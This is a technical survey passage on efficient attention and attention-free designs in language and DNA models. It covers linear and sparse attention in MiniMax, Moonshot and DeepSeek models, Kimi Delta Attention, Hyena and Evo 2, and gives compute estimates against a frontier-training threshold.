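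*Never Train from Scratch* (2023) argues that a fair comparison of long-sequence models "requires data-driven priors", meaning that a model should learn from data before the test and not depend only on assumptions built into its architecture. An architecture that happens to suit dashed lines or nested brackets has an advantage when training starts from random parameters. Pretraining may shrink that advantage, so a ranking of models trained from scratch can be wrong for language models, which are always pretrained.

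In the 2020 Long Range Arena results, most models learned the image task's training pictures well but did badly on new ones, despite extensive attempts to prevent overfitting. Their scores therefore depended heavily on how well each design generalised from few examples. Researchers kept using the benchmark, and in 2021 S4, a network from the family that led to Hyena, solved its Path-X task.

### Why few developers used these designs

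In the December 2021 revision of their survey, Tay and colleagues concluded that no efficient variant had become a standard replacement for the ordinary transformer, which still dominated language and vision. Designs with fixed attention patterns had found some use, mainly in answering questions about long documents. Linear attention had struggled on common benchmarks, and Performer improved more slowly than the ordinary transformer as models grew.

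Designs that needed fewer computations in theory also did not always train faster. A causal version of linear attention needs the running sum at every position. The survey says such a model trains on text several times more slowly than an ordinary transformer, because a simple implementation works through the text from left to right or stores a large matrix for every token. But Katharopoulos and colleagues measured faster training than full attention at every length from 512 tokens up. Both can be right, since the speed Katharopoulos and colleagues measured depended on about 200 lines of custom GPU code. Several other designs also needed custom code, which would not run on Google's TPU chips.

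Contexts were also short, so efficient attention could save little computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a context of 2,048 tokens and used vectors of d = 12,288 entries. In each layer, processing a token takes about 12d², or 1.8 billion, multiplications with the layer's parameters. Full attention also compares the token with about 1,000 earlier tokens on average, at roughly 2d multiplications each. These comparisons add about 25 million multiplications, or 1.4 percent of the total.

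In a small network, with vectors of 512 entries and a text of 4,096 tokens, the same calculation puts the comparisons between tokens at 40 percent of the arithmetic. Removing them looks like a large gain, but most of it disappears when the vectors get longer and the text does not. This is one reason efficient attention could look better in a university experiment than in a company's plans for a large model. The argument is weaker for contexts of 100,000 tokens, which later models reached.

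Full attention also became more efficient without any approximation. In 2019 Child and colleagues wrote GPU code that skipped the half of the attention table covering later tokens, and they recomputed the attention weights when needed instead of storing them. This let them train full-attention networks with hundreds of layers on sequences of 16,384 tokens, so some of the engineering for sparse attention also improved full attention.

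In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which reduces how much data attention moves between a GPU's small, fast on-chip memory and the larger, slower memory beside the chip. A standard implementation writes the whole table of scores to the slow memory, reads it back for the softmax, and moves it again to multiply it by the values. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory, keeps running totals for the softmax, and adds each block's contribution to the output, so it never has to write the full table to the slow memory. The output is the same apart from rounding, so developers can switch without retraining or testing for lost quality.

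FlashAttention's 1.5-fold speedup in the experiment by Sanderson and colleagues is much smaller than Performer's sixfold speedup at 4,000 tokens. But FlashAttention removed the main memory problem without risking a worse model, and few developers with contexts of a few thousand tokens had reason to take that risk.

### GPT-3's sparse layers

GPT-3 is an exception to this pattern. In their description of the architecture, Brown and colleagues write that they used "alternating dense and locally banded sparse attention patterns in the layers", similar to the Sparse Transformer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so 48 of them have sparse attention. The description does not give the width of the band.

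Sparse attention with a local pattern had reached frontier training by May 2020, since GPT-3 used it in half of its attention layers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that was not a mixture of experts. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token.

Sparse attention reached GPT-3 about 13 months after the Sparse Transformer paper of April 2019. Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever wrote that paper, and all four also worked on GPT-3. They did not have to persuade another company to use the design, which probably helps explain the short lag.

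GPT-3 is weaker evidence for the rest of the 2019 design. Its sparse layers were only local, and it used full-attention layers between them where Child and colleagues had used strides and summary positions. Because GPT-3's context was so short, the sparse layers could have saved at most 0.7 percent of the multiplications. The benefit was probably lower memory use, since full attention tables for GPT-3's 96 parallel attention operations have about 400 million entries per layer in total. GPT-3 is not evidence for hashing, low-rank projection or linear attention, and there is no public record of a frontier training run using any of the three before 2023.

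## Efficient attention in large models, 2025–2026

By 2025, contexts had grown so long that the case against efficient attention in GPT-3 no longer applied. Models working on large code projects process hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length full attention takes up most of the computation. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, published enough about successive models to show what happened when they tried to reduce this computation. Several of these models are hybrids, which mix layers of full attention with layers of a kind that needs less computation.

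| Model | Date | Parameters | Active parameters | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 70 linear, 10 full |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 62 full |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | 3 billion | 20 linear, 7 full |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 57 of 60 sparse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear, 24 full |

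Tan and colleagues report the layer count for M3. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), a study of how to run such models on Google's TPU chips, reports the count for Kimi Linear.

### MiniMax-01 and the return to full attention

MiniMax-01 has one layer of full attention after every seven layers of Lightning Attention, a version of linear attention that processes text in blocks to use the GPU more efficiently. MiniMax pretrained it on roughly 11 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at six operations per active parameter per token. That is about a sixteenth of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or so used for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known run at the time, so MiniMax-01 narrowly misses this report's threshold of one-tenth for a frontier run.

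Nine months later MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* His main reason was that MiniMax could not measure how much efficient attention reduced quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the day, including MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts or steps. The engineers built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They did not know whether those tests would predict performance at a still larger scale, or which other weaknesses they had missed.

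Experiments on harder tasks need more compute to distinguish a real difference from chance, which Sun calls ironic for a method meant to save compute. Results also depend on the training data and the optimizer, so an experiment might give the opposite result when repeated on newer data.

The remaining reasons concern infrastructure. In theory linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens. In practice many linear designs spend their time moving data, even during training, and leave much of the GPU idle. Three further problems arise when a company serves the model to users:

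- The fixed-size memory is much more sensitive to low-precision numbers, which companies use to save space.
- Services save the processed form of a text's opening and reuse it when the next request starts the same way (prefix caching). Full attention stores each token separately, so a service can reuse any part of the opening. A linear layer has one running memory, which a service can resume only from a point where it saved a copy.
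- It was unclear how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a cheap model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

Sun thought all three solvable, and wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention.

The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats these arguments and adds measurements of a different design. MiniMax continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens with sliding windows in some of the attention, and compared the result with the full-attention model.

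| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Extracting common words from 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Extracting common words from 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from material in the context | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Software repair, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a telecoms company, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
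| Customer service for a shop, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The loss is large on long texts and close to zero on short ones, which supports MiniMax's complaint about standard tests. But neither document includes a number for linear attention, so the claim that it harmed multi-hop reasoning in MiniMax-01 is supported only by the company's own statement.

MiniMax's sliding-window experiment is weak evidence about networks trained with windows from the start, because MiniMax converted a model that had already learned to use full attention. Sun explains that the patterns for finding distant text form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. He points readers to OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, which use sliding windows. M2's good scores cannot be credited to its attention either, since it differed from MiniMax-01 in size, data and much else. Tan and colleagues, who catalogued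 59 model releases, also warn against treating model quality as evidence for an attention design.

It is plausible that in October 2025 MiniMax lacked a more efficient form of attention that it trusted on long tasks, and that it could not easily tell whether it had found one.

### How M3 selects blocks

Eight months after M2, MiniMax released M3 with sparse attention and a context of a million tokens. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the method, and Sun is one of the co-authors. It keeps ordinary softmax attention but applies it to a few passages that the network picks for each token:

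1. Divide the text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. Compute a short index query for the current token and compare it with a short index key for every earlier token.
3. Give each block the highest score that any of its tokens received.
4. Keep 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
5. Run softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks, of which there are at most 2,048.

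Taking the highest score in a block means that one relevant token is enough to select it, even if the other 127 are irrelevant, whereas an average would dilute that token's score. Moonshot's earlier block design, MoBA, scores much larger blocks by their average key. Each group of attention heads in a layer also selects its own blocks, so one group can attend to the start of a document while another attends to the middle. MiniMax's test model has 64 heads per layer in four groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values, a milder form of multi-query attention.

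Choosing the top 16 blocks gives no gradient, because a slightly higher score usually doesn't change which blocks are chosen. Lai and colleagues therefore train the index with an additional loss, which updates only the index and rewards it for predicting how the real attention distributes its weight over the selected tokens. The model runs full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the index learns, since a random index would keep useful text from reaching the rest of the network.

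The method is still quadratic because the index compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes fewer operations. For a context of about a million tokens, full attention in the test model takes about 17 billion operations per token in each layer. With index vectors of 128 entries, the index takes about 540 million and attention over the selected blocks takes 67 million, which gives the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report. The index accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining operations and limits the saving to 32-fold at any context length.

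Measured speed improved less, because selecting blocks and gathering them from memory also takes time. On Nvidia's H800 chips, MiniMax read a million-token input 14.2 times faster and generated text 7.6 times faster. The MiniMax model card lists 9-fold and 15-fold speedups for M3, but those are relative to M2, a different model.

MiniMax tested quality by training three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters (6 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention after the warm-up, and one switched from full to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens.

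| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Long-text tasks, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Questions about videos (EgoSchema) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |

The model trained with sparse attention from the start beat the full-attention model on 25 of the 34 benchmarks in the main comparison. The converted model won 16, tied three and lost 15. Most of these results have little to do with choosing blocks well. A prompt of fewer than about 2,000 tokens fits within the 16 blocks, so on a short question the sparse model does the same computation as the full one. Results on such questions mainly show that sparse training did not harm the model. The large gain on videos may be real, but MiniMax reports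 only one run of each version, and the converted model did worse than full attention on videos.

After further training on about 140 billion tokens of long documents, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another long-context suite, it scored 45.9 against 46.5. It was a point worse at following chains of variable assignments, a task close to the kind of reasoning that had troubled MiniMax-01. These are good results for a model that attends to only 2,048 tokens at a time, but they stop at 128,000 tokens, whereas the headline speedups are for a million.

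M3 fell short of frontier training. MiniMax announced that its new data pipeline could supply on the order of 100 trillion tokens, but did not say that M3 used that many. Even with 100 trillion tokens, pretraining with 23 billion active parameters would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had used a similar method in a large model before M3. DeepSeek Sparse Attention appeared in September 2025 in an experimental version of its 671-billion-parameter V3.2 model. A small network scores every earlier token, and the model then attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. Lai and colleagues write that, unlike their own design, DeepSeek's selects individual tokens instead of blocks and uses one selection for all attention operations in a layer. Choosing single tokens is more precise, but a GPU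 reads a contiguous block faster than scattered entries.

V3.2 was also converted from a model pretrained with full attention, V3. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain V3, which is also below the frontier threshold for 2025. DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model built for million-token contexts, still uses sparse softmax attention, according to Lai and colleagues.

DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models choose which parts of the text to attend to based on its content, as Reformer did, but they use a trained index instead of random hashing. GPT-3's sparse layers had a fixed local pattern, so their use in 2020 does not show whether content-based selection has reached scale.

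### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot kept working on linear attention. Plain linear attention, derived in the previous section, adds every new value to a memory matrix S and never removes anything. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) changes how the network writes to S. Cerruti and colleagues describe it alongside related mechanisms. Let κ be the feature vector of the new token's key, scaled to length 1, and let v be the token's value.

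1. Forget. The network multiplies each row of the old memory by its own factor between 0 and 1, computed from the current token: S̃ = diag(α)·Sᵢ₋₁.
2. Predict. It looks up what the memory already returns for the new key: v̄ = S̃ᵀκ.
3. Compare. It takes the difference between the new value and this prediction: r = v − v̄.
4. Write. It adds the difference, scaled by a learned strength β between 0 and 1: Sᵢ = S̃ + β·κrᵀ.
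5. Read. The output is Sᵢᵀφ(q), where φ(q) is the feature vector of the query.

Steps 2 to 4 are the delta rule. Suppose a two-row memory holds the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and 20 under (0, 1). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value 60, as when a text corrects an earlier figure. Let β = 1 and α = (1, 0.5).

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory before the new token | 10 | 20 |
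| KDA, after forgetting | 10 | 10 |
| KDA, after writing the difference of 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Plain linear attention | 70 | 20 |

A later query for (1, 0) returns the correct value, 60, with KDA, but a mix of the old and new values with plain linear attention. The forgetting gate has also halved the second row, as it would for content the network treats as outdated.

Gated DeltaNet, used in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, has the same delta rule as KDA but only one forgetting factor for the whole memory of each attention operation, so it cannot keep one row of the memory intact while halving another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA added 5 points on a hard general-knowledge test and 2 to 4 points on extracting information. KDA is also limited, because β sets both how much old content the network removes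 and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 controls the two separately.

The delta rule reduces interference but does not eliminate it. If the value 60 is written to the earlier memory (10, 20) under the key (0.6, 0.8), with β = 1 and no forgetting, the memory becomes (32.8, 50.4). A query for the new key then returns exactly 60, but a query for (1, 0) returns 32.8 instead of 10. Plain linear attention would return 82 for the new key and 46 for (1, 0). A memory of fixed size still cannot hold an unlimited number of separate facts, which is why Moonshot kept some layers of full attention.

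The gates in the released Kimi Linear appear to forget quickly. *Systolic Linear Attention* estimates a time constant for each gate, roughly the number of tokens after which a row has lost most of its content. The median is about one token, and only 0.6 percent exceed 8,000. A few long-lived rows may be enough to carry a topic or a running state across a long text, but they are unlikely to carry the details, which a model can still fetch through its full-attention layers.

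### From Kimi Linear to K3

Moonshot tested KDA at moderate scale in Kimi Linear, which has roughly three KDA layers for every layer of full attention. The company claimed that this mixture beat full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. It also claimed up to 75 percent less memory for stored keys and values and up to six times faster generation at a million tokens. The memory figure follows from the ratio, because three quarters of the layers no longer store keys and values for each token.

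Outside tests mostly agree that KDA performs well at small scale. Cerruti and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, and KDA reached the lowest loss in their sweep when they used the Muon optimizer. Adding full-attention layers to a linear model generally lowered the loss further but slowed training. *Complex KDA* extends the design so that one update can rotate the memory. At 1.3 billion parameters, both KDA and the extended version did better than a transformer. These results don't address Sun's objection, which concerned a weakness that MiniMax had noticed only in a larger model.

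Other companies have also used the design. *Complex KDA* lists Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI among the companies that adopted KDA in 2026, and Qwen's developers among the users of Gated DeltaNet. Other hybrids use state-space models such as Mamba for the layers that need less computation.

Kimi K3 scaled the mix of KDA and full attention from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion in nine months. Its 24 remaining full-attention layers store compressed keys and values. *Kimi K3* reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than K2, but this figure combines the effects of KDA, attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts and better data. Moonshot's launch post does not compare K3 with a full-attention model of the same size, so the company's direct evidence comes from Kimi Linear, which has a thirty-fifth of the active parameters.

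With K3, Moonshot solved one of MiniMax's infrastructure problems. It wrote a prefix cache for KDA and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Moonshot reports that more than 90 percent of input in coding work comes from the cache, at a tenth of the usual price.

The full-attention layers in a hybrid limit how much compute it can save. In K3, 24 of 93 layers compare every pair of tokens, so the design can reduce attention compute by at most a factor of 3.9, even if the linear layers used none. The obvious next step is to make those 24 layers sparse, which K3.1 Pro reportedly does. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an agency report from 24 October 2026, mentions only improved long-context processing and much more compute for post-training, with the weights due by 4 November. If the 24 layers are now sparse, Moonshot converted layers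 trained with full attention, as DeepSeek did, and no layer of K3.1 Pro gives a token direct access to the whole text.

Tan and colleagues compared 11 leading open-weight models in September 2026 and found that attention designs had not converged, but that explicit retrieval of individual tokens persisted. Using sparse attention would depart from this pattern only in part, because a sparse layer still retrieves individual tokens, although it has to estimate which ones to attend to.

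### Was K3 a frontier run?

Linear attention has reached frontier scale only if Moonshot's K3 crossed the threshold of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot has not published K3's training compute, and plausible training token counts would put it on either side of the threshold.

| Assumption about K3's pretraining | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as K2 (15.5 trillion) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 19% |
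| As many tokens as M2 (29.2 trillion) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 36% |
| 80 trillion tokens | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| 100 trillion tokens, the scale MiniMax says it can supply | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 125% |

Reinforcement learning could make up much of a shortfall. If Moonshot spent 1.7 times as much GPU time on it as on pretraining, as Reflection AI did for Beam, and its chips were equally efficient in both phases, K3's total after 29.2 trillion pretraining tokens would be 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly at the threshold. Chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, so the total for that much GPU time would probably be lower.

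Moonshot concedes in *Kimi K3* that its model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the gap. This does not settle whether K3 was trained at frontier scale, because a model can trail if it had less compute or if its developer used the compute less well. If the outside guess about Anthropic's largest model is right, the threshold for frontier training rises to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and K3 would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens in pretraining alone to reach it.

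K3 was therefore probably below the threshold, but by less than a factor of ten under any of these assumptions, given what is publicly known. No other publicly documented model with linear attention has come closer. A published token count could still show that K3 crossed the threshold, in which case linear attention would have reached it about six years after the 2020 paper by Katharopoulos and colleagues.

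## Hyena and long convolutions

The efficient attention designs of 2019 to 2022 kept queries and keys but skipped some of the comparisons between them. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), a group mostly at Stanford, tried to replace attention entirely while keeping three of its properties: the weights depend on the text, any token can draw on any earlier one, and the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text. Their paper *Hyena Hierarchy* describes an operator with all three properties, built from convolutions and multiplications.

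### Long filters and gates

A causal convolution gives each token a weighted sum of its own value and the values before it. The weights form a filter h and depend only on distance:

yₜ = h₀vₜ + h₁vₜ₋₁ + h₂vₜ₋₂ + …

Hyena then multiplies each sum by a gate, a number computed from the token at that position. Suppose three tokens have the values 4, 2 and 1, the filter is (1, 0.5, 0.25), and the gates are 0.5, 0 and 2.

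| Token | Value | Convolution | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1·4 = 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1·2 + 0.5·4 = 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1·1 + 0.5·2 + 0.25·4 = 3 | 2 | 6 |

The gate makes token 3's sum larger or smaller, but token 1 still gets half the weight of token 2 in it, whatever the text. A second round removes this restriction. If Hyena applies the same filter to the results and all the new gates are 1, token 3 ends up with 6 + 0.5·0 + 0.25·2 = 6.5. Had the first gate of token 2 been 1 instead of 0, the answer would have been 8.5, and the relative weights of tokens 1 and 2 would have changed too. In this way the content of the text affects how much of each earlier token gets through. In general, with v as the values, x¹, x², … as the gates and * for convolution, the operator is

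z¹ = v, then zⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ · (hⁿ * zⁿ)

The larger language models in the paper use two rounds and run them separately for each entry of the token vectors.

A filter as long as the text would normally need one parameter for every position. Hyena instead generates the filter with a small network, four layers deep and 64 entries wide, so the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text. The network takes an encoding of the distance t and outputs the weight hₜ, which Hyena multiplies by a window that decays with distance. The window decays faster for some entries of the vector than for others, so some filters concentrate on nearby text and others reach far back.

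Computing a long convolution directly takes about L²/2 multiplications for L tokens, which is no better than attention. Hyena instead uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. Two sequences can then be convolved by multiplying the coefficients of their waves at each frequency. Hyena first pads the values and the filter with zeros to about twice their length, so that the end of the text does not affect the beginning. It then transforms both, multiplies them, and transforms the product back. Each transform takes on the order of L log₂ L operations. For 65,536 tokens, L log₂ L is about one million, while the direct method needs about two billion multiplications. Even with a constant factor of ten, the FFT method takes about 200 times less arithmetic.

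### Recall and language at small scale

Poli and colleagues first tested two-layer models on associative recall, a task on which neural Turing machines had done well. They used long lists of symbol pairs and trained each model on 2,000 examples with 30 different symbols.

| Sequence length | Hyena | Transformer with FlashAttention | RWKV (a recurrent network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100% | 32.4% | 12.4% |
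| 64,000 | 100% | 26.7% | 6.5% |
| 131,000 | 97.2% | Out of memory | 2.3% |

The transformer's low scores are weak evidence about attention in general. Poli and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that transformers learn the task easily on shorter sequences, and can solve it at these lengths with enough training examples and enough memory to fit the sequence. The longest test is also easier than it sounds, because with 30 symbols and 131,000 tokens, each symbol's pair appears more than 2,000 times on average. The model does not have to find a single fact in a long text.

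The language results were more impressive. Hyena matched full attention, while earlier attention-free designs had done much worse. On WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, networks of 125 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.6 with full attention, 18.5 with the best version of Hyena, 25.6 with linear attention and 26.8 with Performer. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better.

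The main comparison used models of 355 million parameters, 15 billion tokens of mixed text and a context of about 2,000 tokens. Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 with 3.93 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a GPT-style transformer reached 9.1 with 4.77 × 10¹⁹. Hyena therefore used 18 percent less compute, which the paper rounds to 20. The reduction comes entirely from not computing the table of attention scores, so it depends on the ratio of context length to token vector length. At GPT-3's dimensions, replacing attention with Hyena would have reduced compute by almost nothing.

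The 18 percent would not have made training faster either. In the paper's speed tests, a Hyena layer became faster than ordinary attention at 2,048 tokens, but faster than FlashAttention only somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, because the FFT uses a GPU less efficiently. A training run on 2,000 tokens would probably have been slower with Hyena than with FlashAttention. At 64,000 tokens the Hyena layer was 100 times faster, but Poli and colleagues did not train a language model at that length. Their longest language run trained a 153-million-parameter model on 16,000-token pieces of books, and they reported no transformer result for comparison. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had only a preliminary run on 5 billion tokens.

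No one seems to have scaled the pure Hyena design much further in language. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) compares methods of reducing attention's computation. It still lists Hyena's largest language model at 1.3 billion parameters, while the largest hybrid in the comparison has 2.8 trillion.

### StripedHyena and the return of attention

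Poli and colleagues had already suggested that mixing in attention might give better results on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Together AI, which had provided computing time for the original work, combined Hyena layers with full attention in StripedHyena-7B, released in December 2023. It chose a mixed design because, as it reports in *Paving the way to efficient architectures* (2023), networks with different kinds of layer beat networks with only one kind at every compute budget. The developers changed the architecture partway through training.

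On short tests StripedHyena did about as well as Mistral 7B, a strong open transformer of the same size. On three long-text tasks it averaged 27.5 against Mistral's 24.2, but the lead came from summarising government reports (27.9 against 17.5), and the two models averaged about the same on the other two tasks. Training on sequences of 64,000 tokens was 20 to 50 percent faster than with an optimised transformer, depending on the batch size. This was far less than the hundredfold speedup for a single Hyena layer, because the rest of the network also takes time and some of the layers were attention.

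### Why language models moved to recurrences

Hyena's long convolutions lose much of their advantage over full attention when a model generates text. In training, the whole text is available and the FFT can process it at once. To generate its 10,000th token, though, the model has to add up contributions from all 9,999 earlier positions, then do the same for the next token. Full attention does the same kind of work. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) attributes the problem to Hyena's lack of a running memory, or state, that it could update token by token. For StripedHyena, Together AI got around this by converting the long filters into recurrences with a small fixed-size state.

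The original reason for not starting with a recurrence was training speed, since a recurrence seemed to require processing the text one token at a time. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from Liquid AI, describes how this reason disappeared. The FFT works only if the filter is the same for every text, but researchers then found that parallel scans, which combine steps in groups instead of strictly in order, also work for recurrences whose updates depend on the input. Mamba and similar networks could therefore train in parallel, generate with a fixed-size state and vary what they keep in that state according to the text. The linear attention in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 also has a fixed-size state.

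Hyena's filters cannot adapt to the content, so only its gates respond to it. According to the 2025 survey, Hyena's remaining weakness is retrieving specific tokens, and the same weakness motivated the selective recurrences.

Liquid AI may have come closest to testing this directly. It ran an automated search for the best small language model for phones and laptops, training and timing candidates with many kinds of layer, including linear attention, state-space models and several kinds of convolution. The search repeatedly produced models with a few attention layers and a majority of gated convolutions with a filter of length 3, which mix each token only with the two before it. Adding linear attention, state-space layers or further convolutions did not improve quality at the same speed and memory. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten of these convolution layers and six attention layers.

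Hyena already applied a short filter to its values and gates before the long convolutions. Liquid AI kept this minor component and dropped the long convolutions. Michael Poli, Hyena's first author, was affiliated with Liquid AI by early 2025, so the company probably did not drop them out of unfamiliarity. But it tuned its architecture search for serving one user at a time on a small chip, and it makes no claim about large servers. Its largest model has 8.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active. At six operations per active parameter per token, none of its models took more than about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, so the short convolutions have not reached frontier scale either.

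### Hyena in biology

DNA sequences are written in four letters, and a single changed letter can cause a disease. Models that treat every letter as a token can detect such changes directly, but their inputs become very long. *GENERator* (2025) presents a rival DNA model that groups the letters in sixes, so 6,144 letters take only 1,024 tokens. With one token per letter, full attention would need 36 times as many comparisons.

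*HyenaDNA* (2023) applied the Hyena operator to the human genome with contexts of up to a million letters. According to *CodonMoE* (2025), this was 500 times the context of earlier DNA models with full attention, and training was up to 160 times faster. But in the *GENERator* comparison, the model did not beat models trained to fill in hidden letters, probably because it had only 55 million parameters.

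The larger models use the StripedHyena mixture. For Evo, released in 2024, the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, and its partners trained more than 300 networks of 6 million to 1 billion parameters on DNA, comparing a modern transformer, Mamba, Hyena and StripedHyena at increasing compute budgets. According to Arc Institute's *Evo* announcement, transformers scaled worse than the other architectures when each DNA letter was a token. After this test, which is the kind Wang and colleagues recommend, the institute trained a model more than six times the size of the largest test network.

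| Model | Parameters | Training data (letters) | Longest context | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 55 million | Human genome | 1 million | – |
| Evo | 6.45 billion | 300 billion | 131,072 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1 million | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 1 million | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

The compute figures are again six times parameters times tokens. The parameters and data for Evo come from *NABench* (2025), a benchmark study of DNA models, and those for Evo 2 come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues).

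Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, combines short, medium and long convolutions with attention. Brixi and colleagues report that at 40 billion parameters it trained up to 1.3 times as fast as an optimised transformer on sequences of 16,000 DNA letters and 3 times as fast on a million. They pretrained the model on stretches of only 8,192 letters before extending the context, so its speed advantage was probably small in that first stage. They also found it reached a lower loss on DNA than transformers did. In a recall test, the finished model could find a 100-letter sequence hidden among a million random letters.

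### Was Evo 2 a frontier run?

NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* page describes Evo 2 as the largest AI model for biology. The larger version was trained on 2,048 NVIDIA H100 chips and used 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 60,000 times the compute of the 355-million-parameter Hyena model of two years earlier. That was still less than half the frontier threshold in early 2025, about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By September 2026 the threshold had risen to more than 20 times Evo 2's total.

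Evo 2 models DNA from all kinds of organisms and cannot answer a question in English, so a larger run would not have made it a general-purpose model. Hyena therefore belongs with the designs that researchers trained at large scale in another field.

Evo 2's training took about two thirds of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, so networks that mix long convolutions with attention can be trained at very large scale. Hyena's absence from the largest language models therefore can't be because such networks break down beyond a few billion parameters.

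### Why DNA suits the design

The most obvious reason long convolutions suit DNA is sequence length, because the saving from the FFT grows with it. The tiny alphabet probably matters as well. A language model often needs one particular earlier token, such as a person's name, and attention is very good at finding it. A single letter of DNA carries little information, and much of what a model can learn lies in patterns over distance. Genes, for example, are written in groups of three letters, and Brixi and colleagues found this pattern in Evo 2's predictions. A filter whose weights depend only on distance can easily represent it. In the recall tests in *Hyena Hierarchy*, the weaker kinds of long filter fell further behind as the number of symbols grew, which also fits this account.

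Some of the transformer's disadvantage on DNA may come from tuning. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compares 1-billion-parameter DNA models with and without Hyena layers. The pure transformers consistently broke down around step 10,000 of training until the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold. Using the same learning rate for every architecture would have made the transformer look worse than it is.

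StripedHyena 2 also faces competition in DNA modeling. *dnaHNet* (2026) introduces a hierarchical DNA model and compares it with StripedHyena 2 and transformers in more than 100 training runs of up to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fitted curves imply that, across the twentyfold range of compute tested, perplexity fell by about 3 percent for transformers, 11 percent for StripedHyena 2 and 16 percent for dnaHNet. These are the developers' own measurements, and Evo 2 used about 28,000 times as much training compute as the largest run.

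## RETRO and language models with built-in retrieval

Enlarging a language model gives it more room to memorise its training text, but also adds computation to every prediction. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) wanted the extra memory without the extra computation. Their Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer (RETRO), described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, looks up similar passages in a text database every 64 tokens and processes them through extra layers inside the network.

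### How RETRO finds and reads passages

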